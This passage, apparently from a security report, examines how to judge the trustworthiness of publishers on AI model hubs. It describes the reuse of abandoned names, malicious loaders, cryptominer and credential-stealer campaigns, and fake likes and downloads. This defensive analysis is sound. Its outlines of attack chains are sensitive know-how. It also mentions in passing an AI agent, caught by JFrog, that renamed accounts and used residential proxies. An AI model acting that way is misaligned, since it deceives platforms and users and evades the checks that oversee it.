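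After finding a similar name, ConfuGuard checks the package's metadata for innocent explanations. The package may share maintainers with the original, serve a different purpose, come from an approved organisation or have moved from another address. ConfuGuard calculates the final risk score as a weighted sum of such rules. In tests, these checks reduced the false-positive rate from 77% to 13%. In production, human analysts confirmed 301 attacks among 1,561 flagged packages across the registries, so 81% of the alerts were false alarms. That rate is good for a team of analysts, but far too high for a public warning label. The developers were still adjusting the system during that period, and a later version may do better.

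Some of the rules would be easy to satisfy. One treats a package as legitimate if it has more than five versions or an update in the past 30 days, and every new upload meets the second condition. Copied documentation is also ambiguous, since one ConfuGuard rule treats a near-identical description as a sign of a harmless fork (an openly modified copy) and another treats it as a sign of deliberate imitation.

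On a model hub, the files can help show whether an account that republishes a laboratory's model is impersonating the laboratory. An exact mirror should have weight files with the same hashes as the original, which the hub can check without running the model. A quantised copy has different files, so the hub has to check whether the model card credits the original laboratory and makes clear who did the conversion. An impostor can meet both conditions, but the account then no longer passes itself off as the laboratory.

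A check for confusing names can flag a package before it contains malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 confirmed attacks on npm that used confusing names. In 32 of them, or 13.3%, the attacker added the malware at least five days after the first release, so a malware scan on the first day would have found nothing, even though the name was already suspicious. Checking for similar names doesn't help when the attacker controls the genuine name.

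### Stolen accounts and access tokens

A thief who takes over a publisher's account gets its name, badge, history and followers. The thief may not need a password, because many publishers upload with an access token, a secret string that lets a program act for the account. Anyone who finds the token in a leaked settings file can use it until the owner cancels it.

Organisations have more people whose access must be secured than individual publishers do. Jiang and colleagues found in 2023 that any member with write permission could change any of the organisation's models, so one careless member could expose them all. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a partial remedy from June that lets organisations on its Enterprise plan create service accounts for automated jobs, with tokens that allow only what each job needs.

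The same month, Hugging Face began letting publishers upload from GitHub, GitLab and other build systems without storing a token there. The hub accepts an upload after the build system proves which project is running the job. This leaves no long-lived secret in the build system to steal, but an attacker who takes over the GitHub project can still publish through it.

This also helps the hub spot unusual uploads. If a laboratory has sent every release through one build system for a year, an upload from an individual member's new token deserves a check before it goes public. The hub can see the change in its own logs, whereas a user sees only another release from a trusted name. Honest publishers change their tools too, so the hub should ask a second administrator to confirm the upload rather than block the account.

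### Abandoned names

An attacker has no need to steal an account if its owner gives up the name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explained the problem with a fictional company called DentalAI. Its model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images, and clinics' software loads it as DentalAI/toothfAIry. The attack then takes three steps:

1. DentalAI deletes its organisation from Hugging Face. Requests for the model return an error, and the clinics' software stops working.
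2. The name becomes free, and an attacker registers a new organisation called DentalAI.
3. The attacker uploads a malicious model named toothfAIry. Any software that still uses the old address works again, but with the attacker's files.

The clinics might notice the interruption, but there is none if DentalAI transfers the model before deleting its organisation. Suppose Dentalligence, another company, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the clinics have no reason to change their software. When the attacker registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, that model takes precedence over the redirect. The clinics' software then switches to the attacker's files, even though the genuine model is still online at Dentalligence/toothfAIry.

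Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Each catalogue listed several models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which gives someone remote command-line access to the machine that loads the model. They deployed the models themselves, and both shells worked. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they got the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which would give an attacker initial access to a customer's systems.

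These tests show that the attack works, but not that criminals have used it. Unit 42 found thousands of possible targets on GitHub, including some well-known projects, that referred to models under names anyone could register. Kaggle's catalogue also listed several such models.

Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks the deployment of models whose publishers have disappeared. Neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, although the researchers had notified both companies.

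Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how the security company took over sberbank-ai, the former name of the organisation ai-forever, in 2023. The organisation's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face kept a list of popular names that nobody could register again, but staff added names by hand and had missed this one. Legit Security proposed retiring names automatically, as GitHub does. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) reports that Hugging Face disagreed and added only sberbank-ai to the list.

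Hugging Face's current policy on reusing old names is hard to establish from outside. In the forum thread *How to change your username*, a user who went through the documentation in July 2026 found that renaming or transferring a single repository redirects the old address and preserves its downloads and likes. The user found no published rule on what happens to the old name when a whole organisation changes its name. In *Claiming inactive username*, an employee wrote that Hugging Face does not remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people.

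If a hub tracks publishers by their permanent IDs, a new owner of an old name starts with no history. Users can't always see the ID, but they can compare dates. If a paper from 2022 cites DentalAI/toothfAIry and the DentalAI account dates from 2026, the name has probably changed hands. This check fails if an attacker gives the vacant name to an older account, and renaming an account is easy, as the agent in the JFrog case showed. Transferred repositories keep their downloads and likes, so a hub should also avoid crediting the new owner with popularity the model gained under the previous one.

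The simplest remedy would be for hubs never to reissue a name that someone has used to publish a model. Some newcomers would have to pick another name, which seems a minor inconvenience.

### What a pinned revision protects against

Until a hub does that, users can protect themselves by pinning a revision to its commit hash, which Legit Security reports was Hugging Face's own advice. The hash depends on the repository's contents and history, so an attacker who recreates a repository under the old name can't reproduce it with different files. The user's request then fails, which alerts them to the change. A legitimate transfer keeps the repository's history, so the same hash should still work through the redirect.

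Pinning does not make the first download safer. For example, Mir2k's original files already contained a trojan. A pinned model also receives no corrections, so someone has to review each new revision and decide whether to adopt it.

Users can easily leave part of a model unpinned. They need to specify the full hash of one revision, because a branch name such as "main" always refers to the latest version. Programs often load the tokenizer with a separate command, which needs its own hash, and a model's custom code may be in a different repository. Unit 42 also found model names in default settings and example notebooks, where developers may not think to look. Users who deploy a model from a cloud catalogue may be unable to choose the revision.

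A hash does not keep the files online, so if the publisher deletes the repository, software that depends on it stops working. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. Later changes to the publisher's account do not affect that copy, but the account matters again when the user downloads an update.

### Signed models

Pinning lets a user check that the files haven't changed since an earlier download. A digital signature can show who released them, even on the first download. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs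 the manifest. The user's software checks the signature, rehashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The check fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these files and that nobody, including the hub, altered them afterwards. Checking signatures would expose someone who had taken over an abandoned name or stolen only the hub account, because neither would have the original owner's key. But the user has to know which key to expect, because anyone can create a key and use it to put a valid signature on malware.

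Keys can also leak. To limit the damage, the format supports Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates, so the publisher has no permanent key to guard. Each certificate is tied to an identity such as an email account, but a thief who controls that identity can still obtain one.

Signing is not evidence of good intentions or good quality. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that it does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Including a benchmark score in the signed statement makes it hard for the publisher to deny the claim later, but the score may still be inflated. The signed weights may also contain a backdoor that the publisher or an insider added before the release.

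Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer announced the first stable version of the model-signing tools in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and its *Model Signature Verification* explains how users can check the signatures. HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle is also adopting the format. Signing is easier for NVIDIA than for an open hub because NVIDIA controls both the models and the catalogue. Hugging Face would have to persuade many independent publishers to manage keys or identities, and users to check the signatures.

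An older form of signing on Hugging Face lets publishers sign each commit with a personal key, which shows who made the change. Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) in a snapshot from August 2022, and only two verified organisations used them. No comparable public count seems to exist for 2026. If the share is still anywhere near that low, a missing signature is no reason to suspect an ordinary publisher. But if a publisher signs every release, as NVIDIA does on NGC, a single unsigned model would be a strong reason to stop and check.

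## Download counts and their concentration

Few publishers sign their models, but almost every model page displays a download count. The count is the number of requests for certain files, many of them made automatically by software, but newcomers can easily take a large count to mean many satisfied users. A publisher's downloads may also come almost entirely from one repository, one week or one machine. Such concentration looks suspicious, but it is common among honest publishers too.

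### What Hugging Face counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures downloads by counting requests for a few "query files". A repository can hold dozens of files, so counting them all could record one user's download as dozens. For most models the query file is config.json, the configuration file, but some libraries use others. For models made with NVIDIA's NeMo library, for example, the hub counts requests for files ending in .nemo.

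The hub counts as downloads both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which only ask for details such as its size and version. When a program loads a model already saved on the machine, Hugging Face's client library normally sends a HEAD request to check for a newer version. A server that restarts 50 times in a day can therefore add 50 downloads, even if it fetched the weights only once, months ago.

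The hub has a separate rule for GGUF files. It counts every one downloaded, because each is a complete model and most people take only one. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF versions adds ten downloads to its count.

The rules can also miss real use. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that downloads through direct links and the Python library did not increase the total. The publisher then added a dummy config.yaml, and the hub counted requests for that file. In another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a publisher whose download counts stayed at zero traced the problem to a library tag with help from Hugging Face's support staff.

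According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, public totals include repeat downloads by the same user. The hub counts dataset downloads more strictly, treating everything that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download (Hugging Face, *Datasets Download Stats*). The rules for models do not mention such a window.

These rules still seemed to apply in June 2026, when a participant in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* summarised them. The thread was about drops in all-time download totals, which are cumulative and should never fall. A user who saved the totals every day found that the figure for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped 8.6%, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, between 8 and 13 June. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell by 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working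 on it, but gave no cause.

Other distortions are harder to notice. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post from Hugging Face's own research-data group, yjernite lists VPNs, cloud machines whose addresses keep changing, and spam downloads that the hub may remove later. The post advises researchers to treat the counts as a noisy variable.

### Automated downloads

Software projects often run automated tests many times a day, and these tests may download a small model from the hub. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for serving language models. Its tests kept downloading OPT-125M, an old Meta model that few people actually used. The vLLM developers needed a small model for testing and raised its download count unintentionally.

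One of Hugging Face's own services has inflated download counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee explained that the hub's hosted inference service was loading it.

Automated requests can produce very large download counts. In *Report*, llama-anon pointed to a model from MIT with 758 million downloads in one month, an average of about 290 a second, and asked whether the counter was broken. A faulty counter or a widely used program that repeatedly requests the same file could explain the figure, and neither would reflect badly on MIT.

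A download count therefore measures how often people and programs requested the query files. It doesn't reliably indicate the number of users, and a repository can have downloads even if it contains no model.

### Three kinds of concentration

Since totals are so unreliable, an analyst might look instead at how a publisher's downloads are distributed. They can be concentrated in a few repositories, in a short period or among a few users. The same formula works for all three. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure whether a few companies dominate a market, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to models, developers and countries. For one publisher's repositories, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

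H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first repository's share of the publisher's downloads, s₂ the second's, and so on. If one repository has all the downloads, H is 1. If ten repositories have equal shares, each contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and H is 0.1.

The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of repositories, meaning how many equally popular repositories would produce the same index. It equals 1 in the first example and 10 in the second. Computing H across days or users instead gives an effective number of days or users.

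The three versions require very different access to data:

| Downloads divided among | Who can compute it |
|---|---|
| A publisher's repositories | Anyone, from public totals |
| Days or weeks | The hub, the publisher on a paid plan, or an outsider who has saved the counts regularly |
| Users | The hub, or the publisher if it buys detailed logs |

The forum thread *Model download statistics* shows that anyone can look up a model's creation date, likes, downloads in the past 30 days, all-time downloads and number of derived models. Comparing the two download counts gives a crude measure of concentration over time, but they will always be the same for a repository less than 30 days old.

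The hub offers daily download figures to organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans, but only for their own repositories. The most expensive plan also offers logs that distinguish users by a scrambled account ID or IP address, again only for an organisation's own repositories. An outsider who wants a proper daily series must therefore start saving the totals before anything suspicious happens, and then deal with corrections like those in June.

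### The qwen2-tiny campaign

The security company Pluto Security uncovered a campaign in autumn 2026 with a very uneven distribution of downloads. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that an attacker published 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, starting in September. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted owners of GPU servers who used Xinference or GPUStack, two platforms for running models. If a server allowed custom code, the attacker's Python ran before any weights loaded.

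The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The program also deleted rival miners, and some versions gave the attacker remote command-line access.

Pluto's researchers found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after the researchers complained, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a version that could break out of a container and take over the server running it. Hugging Face's automatic scans had missed the threat. The hub eventually blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account, htt0118, was still online when Antipov's article appeared on 31 October.

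The campaign had more than 32,000 downloads, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 by 28 October. Taking 32,000 as the total and treating the seven accounts as one publisher, the calculation is:

1. The share of qwen2-tiny is 28,412 / 32,000 = 0.888, and its square is 0.788.
2. The other 30 repositories have 3,588 downloads between them. If they divide these equally, their squares add 0.0004. If one repository has them all, its square adds 0.013.
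3. H is therefore between 0.79 and 0.80, and the effective number of repositories is about 1.3.

A hub could do this calculation only after linking the seven accounts. Scored alone, the account that owned qwen2-tiny would have an index of at least 0.79, because its total downloads can't exceed the campaign's. The other six accounts could have almost any index.

The number of victims is unknown, and Pluto's researchers warn against equating downloads with infected servers. But some servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

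The model's disguise as a tiny test model makes the download total even harder to interpret. Automated systems might load such a model all day, so a few servers restarting repeatedly could account for all 28,412 downloads. The downloads could also come from the attacker or from security researchers' scanners. Antipov's account gives no breakdown by user.

### Honest publishers with one popular model

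An index of 0.79 looks alarming until one calculates it for well-known publishers. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) analyses all-time downloads up to 1 October 2025. MIT got 99% of its downloads from one audio classifier, and the company Falcons.ai got 99% from a detector of explicit images. Squaring 0.99 gives an index of at least 0.98 for each, higher than for the malicious campaign:

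| Publisher | Index | Effective number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| The qwen2-tiny campaign | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| MIT | at least 0.98 | at most 1.02 |
| Falcons.ai | at least 0.98 | at most 1.02 |
| Anyone with a single downloaded repository | 1 | 1 |

The figure for Mir2k comes from ThreatRoundup, which lists 1,488 downloads for one of the account's trojan-carrying models and 458 for the other. Mir2k's lower index means only that users downloaded both models, not that the account is safer than MIT.

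The last row covers many honest publishers, such as students with one finished project and researchers who uploaded the model from their only paper. Some large publishers, such as NVIDIA, have downloads spread more evenly across their models, but it would be unreasonable to expect that of everyone.

The Gini coefficient, which Longpre and colleagues also use, doesn't solve the problem. It runs from 0, when all shares are equal, towards 1, when one participant has nearly everything. For Mir2k's two malicious models it is 0.26. The account also had 12 empty repositories, and including them as zeros raises the coefficient to 0.89. The empty repositories don't change H, because the square of zero is zero. Honest publishers also leave empty or abandoned repositories behind, so the Gini coefficient would penalise them too.

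If half of honest publishers had an index of 0.79 or more, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 even if every malicious publisher did too. Given Düzgün's count of five malicious repositories among 226,310, that ratio would raise the chance of malice from one in 45,000 to one in 23,000. The one-half figure is illustrative, because nobody seems to have published the distribution of the index across publishers. Researchers could calculate it for the entire hub from public totals.

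An attacker can also easily lower the index. Repeat requests count as downloads, so automated traffic to the attacker's other repositories would spread the downloads out. If four more repositories in the campaign had matched qwen2-tiny's total, the index would have been about 0.2. Honest publishers with one successful model have no reason to do this, so a rule against concentration would increasingly flag them instead of attackers.

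### How downloads divide across the hub

A few models receive most of the downloads on the hub, as happens within a publisher that has one popular model. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports 45.4 billion downloads across the hub. The 50 entities, which are companies, universities, individuals and other groups, have 3.41% of the hub's models and received 80.22% of its downloads. Only 1,000 of their models, about one in 2,100 on the hub, received 77.89% of all downloads.

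Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal logs to remove much of the repetition by counting at most one download per user per day. They then collected the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025. The resulting 2,875 models made up 0.15% of the hub's models and received 49.6% of all downloads, a much smaller share than in the raw figures. The two lists follow different rules, so they aren't strictly comparable, but repeated automated requests probably explain much of the difference.

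The totals differ even more. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, about a twentieth of the raw total on 1 October. The ratio is approximate because the studies cover slightly different dates and sets of models, but it suggests that a typical raw total is many times larger than the number of separate daily users behind it.

Even these cleaner data included old models that software keeps downloading automatically. Longpre and colleagues therefore used a second filter for much of their analysis, counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. With that filter, concentration among developers fell sharply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen grew popular.

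The counting period also affects which model ranks first. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found that Falcons.ai's image detector had the most downloads. A few months later, it ranked seventh in all-time downloads. The rankings probably differ because Laufer and colleagues used the hub's standard download field, which covers 30 days.

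At the other end, most models are rarely downloaded. Of the 1.88 million models on the hub, Longpre and colleagues set aside more than a million that had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. A low count is therefore no more suspicious than a high one. Most of the malicious models that Ali and Case found had no downloads when detected, but that is also normal for a new upload.

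### Downloads relative to age

Dividing downloads by a repository's age might expose models that become popular too quickly. The malicious repositories from 2026 have very different rates:

| Repository | Downloads | Time online | Downloads per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2-tiny | 28,412 | at most 58 days | at least 490 |
| Mir2k's first model | 1,488 | 5 days | 300 |
| Mir2k's second model | 458 | 3 days | 150 |
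| Fake Qwen2 with remote access | 108 | 3 days | 36 |

The last row comes from *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours for the fake OpenAI release from May, far above this range, though someone may have inflated the number.

A threshold of 100 downloads a day would flag the first three repositories in the table, but also every successful honest release. Thousands of people may try a new model from a well-known laboratory on its first day. The rule would work better if it applied only to unknown publishers, but then it would mainly flag newcomers whose work had just become popular. No study appears to have compared download rates for malicious and honest repositories of the same age.

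Creation dates add a smaller error. Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022, and Laufer and colleagues found that every older model carries that date. A model from March 2019 therefore appears three years younger than it is, which inflates its daily download rate. The error barely affects new malware, but it would distort a comparison with established models.

Patient attackers can stay below any fixed download rate. They can also take over an old repository, whose age keeps its average rate low, and add a malicious file to it.

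### Downloads without discussions or derived models

A model with thousands of downloads but no discussions or descendants might deserve a closer look, because people who use a model sometimes ask questions about it, report faults or build on it. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants in Laufer and colleagues' data, most of them adapted or compressed versions. The qwen2-tiny model contained no weights, so nobody could have fine-tuned it.

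However, many useful models have no other models built from them. Laufer and colleagues note that quantised models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) are much less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants. People usually download a GGUF conversion to run it, and go back to the original model if they want to modify it.

These final versions are a large part of the hub. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community received over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. These three groups mainly repackage models for particular programs. A rule that flagged popular models without descendants would catch much of their work, as well as small models that developers use only for testing.

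Discussions have the same weakness. Users have little to discuss when a file works without trouble, and a program that reloads a model every hour adds downloads but no discussion. Testing whether discussions help identify malicious models would require comparing malicious and benign models of the same type, age and number of downloads, and no such comparison seems to exist.

An attacker can also manufacture this evidence. The hub relies on uploaders to declare most family relationships, so a second account can publish a copy and name the first account's model as its parent. Automated accounts can post questions and grateful replies. Descendants would be better evidence if the hub compared their weights with the parent's and counted only those from established publishers with no other link to the parent's publisher. A much simpler check would have been enough for qwen2-tiny, because its repository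 had no weights.

### Sudden rises

Models from honest publishers can gain downloads suddenly. A popular program may start using one by default, or a company may add one to a test that runs on thousands of machines. The MIT model's 758 million downloads in a month would trigger almost any growth-based alarm.

Download counts can jump even when usage hasn't changed. If Hugging Face restored the 1.7 million downloads that Qwen3.5-4B lost in June, an outsider comparing daily totals would see a false surge. A publisher who corrected a wrong library tag could also go from zero to thousands of downloads without gaining users.

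A sudden rise in downloads is more informative when it coincides with another change. Mir2k's downloads, for example, jumped in the day after the attacker changed the chat templates. The attacker may have inflated the count, or users may have discovered the models that day. When a rise coincides with a new revision, many people may be running files that nobody has checked, so the hub should rescan those repositories first.

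Attackers can avoid such an alarm by spreading artificial requests over several weeks. Without published daily download histories for both malicious and honest models, nobody can know how many attacks the alarm would catch or how many honest releases it would interrupt.

### Counting users instead of requests

A hub can use its logs to count how many different users made the requests, which public totals don't show. The effective number of users is one way to summarise this. Suppose that one server made 20,000 of qwen2-tiny's 28,412 requests and that 8,412 other users made one each. The server's share is 0.704, so H is about 0.50 and the effective number of users is only two. That figure correctly shows that one source dominates, but it doesn't reflect the more than 8,000 other users who are possible victims. The hub should therefore look at the number of distinct users as well.

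If one user makes most of a model's downloads, that is weak evidence against the publisher. The test systems that load OPT-125M would produce the same pattern, and the publisher doesn't control them. The evidence would be stronger if something linked the requests to the publisher, such as a shared login or IP address. Even then, the publisher may be an honest developer testing the model on a company server.

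Counting users makes inflation harder because an attacker needs many apparent identities instead of one machine, though residential proxies like those available to the AI agent that JFrog caught can supply them. The count can also be too low, because a university or company may put hundreds of real people behind one address. Hugging Face has the logs to measure how well user concentration separates malicious models from legitimate ones, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

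A publisher also can't prevent strangers from requesting its files. If a hub lowered a publisher's score for suspicious downloads, a rival could trigger the penalty by sending automated requests for an honest publisher's files. Ignoring suspicious downloads is safer, and it removes most of the benefit of faking them.

Downloads are more useful for deciding which suspicious repository to examine first. If two models each have a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and one reaches 5,000 users a week while the other reaches five, the hub should examine the first one sooner. For this purpose, Düzgün treats the download total as an upper limit on the number of people affected. A hub can use its own count of distinct users, which gives a better estimate of the number of people at risk and is harder for an attacker to manipulate.

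## Likes, followers and trending rank

Software can add thousands of downloads to a model by accident, but a like takes a deliberate action by a registered account, and each account can like a repository only once. Likes therefore seem closer to a count of the people who value a model. Follower counts apply to the publisher, because a user who follows an account gets news of everything it releases. Trending rank orders repositories by recent attention, which helps users find good new work that hasn't yet built up a large total. All three measures become unreliable when one person controls hundreds of accounts.

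### How the trending list works

Hugging Face sorts its main models page by trending rank by default. The site lists about three million models, so a place at the top is very valuable to an unknown publisher.

Anyone can read Hugging Face's trending list, but the formula behind it doesn't seem to be public. Sylvain Lesage, a Hugging Face employee, set up a daily record of the top 20 models, datasets and Spaces (hosted web pages, usually demonstrations of a model). Lesage wrote that the list reflects the likes of the past week, called it a vanity metric and warned that some users might be tempted to generate fake likes. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether downloads and updates also count, and the only reply was that the formula was probably not public. The hub's client library has a trendingScore field, according to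 Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, so an outsider can look up a model's score but not how the hub calculates it.

A high rank doesn't show that something works. In the thread *Trending*, a user reported that about six of the eight Spaces then on the list failed when they tried them, although all eight had plenty of likes.

Some automated ratings still treat popularity as evidence that a model can be trusted. HOL's *Model Index*, one of 17 inputs to a trust score, uses a model's downloads and trending status as signs of real adoption by developers. In May 2026, both would have counted in favour of a repository that installed malware.

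### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. In early May an account called Open-OSS published a repository named privacy-filter. Its model card was copied from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. HiddenLayer found that the only real difference was an instruction to copy the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux or macOS.

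The loader first ran a dummy model and printed fake training output to look like ordinary setup code. It then called a function whose name suggested a file-integrity check. This function fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing snippets of data, and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft Defender to ignore the malware and launched a credential stealer. The stealer collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a message.

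The command was hosted on an outside site, so the attacker could switch the malware without creating a new revision. Pinning the repository to a hash would have frozen the loader but not the program it downloaded.

The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. That is an average of nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and had already said so about the downloads in its first advisory, written while the repository was still online. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless treated downloads as infections and reported malware on more than 240,000 computers. The true number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

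### The accounts behind the likes

HiddenLayer sorted the 667 accounts that had liked the repository by the form of their names:

| Form of the name | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, last name, three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective and noun, four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Neither | 10 | 1.5% |

Many real people have names like these, so the form is weak evidence about any single account, but the uniformity of the group is much stronger evidence. Even if half of all honest users had names of the first form, which is surely far too high, a random group of 667 would contain about 334 of them and would hardly ever contain more than 375. A university that generates usernames for its students could innocently produce such uniformity, but that would be an odd explanation for hundreds of likes on a one-day-old imitation of an OpenAI model.

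An attacker can easily avoid the pattern by using a more varied name generator or imitating real usernames. A filter for these two username forms would work only until the attacker noticed it.

The accounts' other activity was more useful. Some of them also followed the account anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery. Most of the repositories were named like versions of popular models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six contained a loader.py that worked almost exactly like the one in the fake OpenAI release and fetched its command from the same address.

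An overlap between the accounts that liked the model and anthfu's followers could lead an investigator to anthfu, but the total of 667 likes could not, because many honest models have as many. Suppose that anthfu had 500 followers and the hub had a million active accounts (both figures are invented, since HiddenLayer gives neither). If the two groups were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 667 × 500 / 1,000,000, or about a third of one account. Some overlap is normal because people with similar interests follow similar publishers, but a few dozen shared accounts between two obscure publishers would be worth investigating.

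Shared followers alone don't prove that one person runs both accounts, because two strangers who bought followers from the same seller would also share them. Here the followers suggested a link and the code confirmed it. The command address common to both loaders is much stronger evidence, since whoever controlled that address decided what both would run. Such links are also harder to hide than name patterns, because an attacker needs a separate set of follower accounts and separate infrastructure for each publisher.

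If somebody had examined anthfu's files in April, a search for the command address in them would have exposed the fake OpenAI release as soon as it went online.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Research on fake engagement is more advanced for GitHub, where users give stars instead of likes and a public archive records when each account gave one. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) used a tool called StarScout to search the archive's records from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars.

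StarScout looks for two patterns that sellers of stars can't easily avoid. If sellers create throwaway accounts for each order, the accounts show low activity, meaning that they star one repository, do at most one other thing there on the same day, and then do nothing more. If sellers reuse accounts to deliver many orders on time, the accounts act in lockstep, starring the same repositories at around the same time. Under the study's settings, a lockstep group has at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

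This produced 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Many were on popular, legitimate repositories, which fake accounts apparently star as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all stars ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars in the month was among those 18,617.

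Nobody can see directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers checked their labels in two indirect ways. First, they tried StarScout on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a known malware operation that used fake stars. It found 81% of the operation's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. Second, they looked at how many of the suspects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with a random sample:

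| Share deleted | Before the two conditions | After the two conditions | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected repositories | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Repositories with low-activity stars | 14% | 79% | 5% |
| All suspected accounts | 19% | 57% | 4% |

Deletion is an imperfect check, because GitHub removes malware and pirated software whether or not its stars are fake. But the second row shows why simple rules are risky, since having many one-star accounts meant little until the researchers also required a spike that dominated the repository's total stars.

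Most of the deleted repositories were named as pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers infer that they were probably disguised malware. In a sample of the repositories that remained, about 30% were spam or phishing, while others were real projects, including academic code and start-ups' AI products. Fake stars can therefore be a sign of vanity or marketing as well as of an attack.

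Fake stars did little to win lasting attention. In the researchers' statistical model, a 1% increase in a repository's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a small decline. A 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much. These are correlations, and a developer who buys stars may also neglect the project. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending page, though the archive covers just five programming languages.

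None of this would discourage the attacker behind the fake OpenAI release, who needed attention for only a day.

### Applying the method to a model hub

Likes on a model hub have the same structure as stars (an account, a repository and a time), so the lockstep method should transfer, but with different settings. StarScout counts stars by the month, while Open-OSS went from nothing to first place in less than a day, so a hub would need to search for groups every hour or so. The ten-repository minimum is also too high. Open-OSS and anthfu had only seven known malicious repositories between them, so StarScout's lockstep rule would have missed them unless the same accounts had also liked other repositories. Lowering the minimum would catch more attackers but also more groups of classmates and colleagues who like each other's work.

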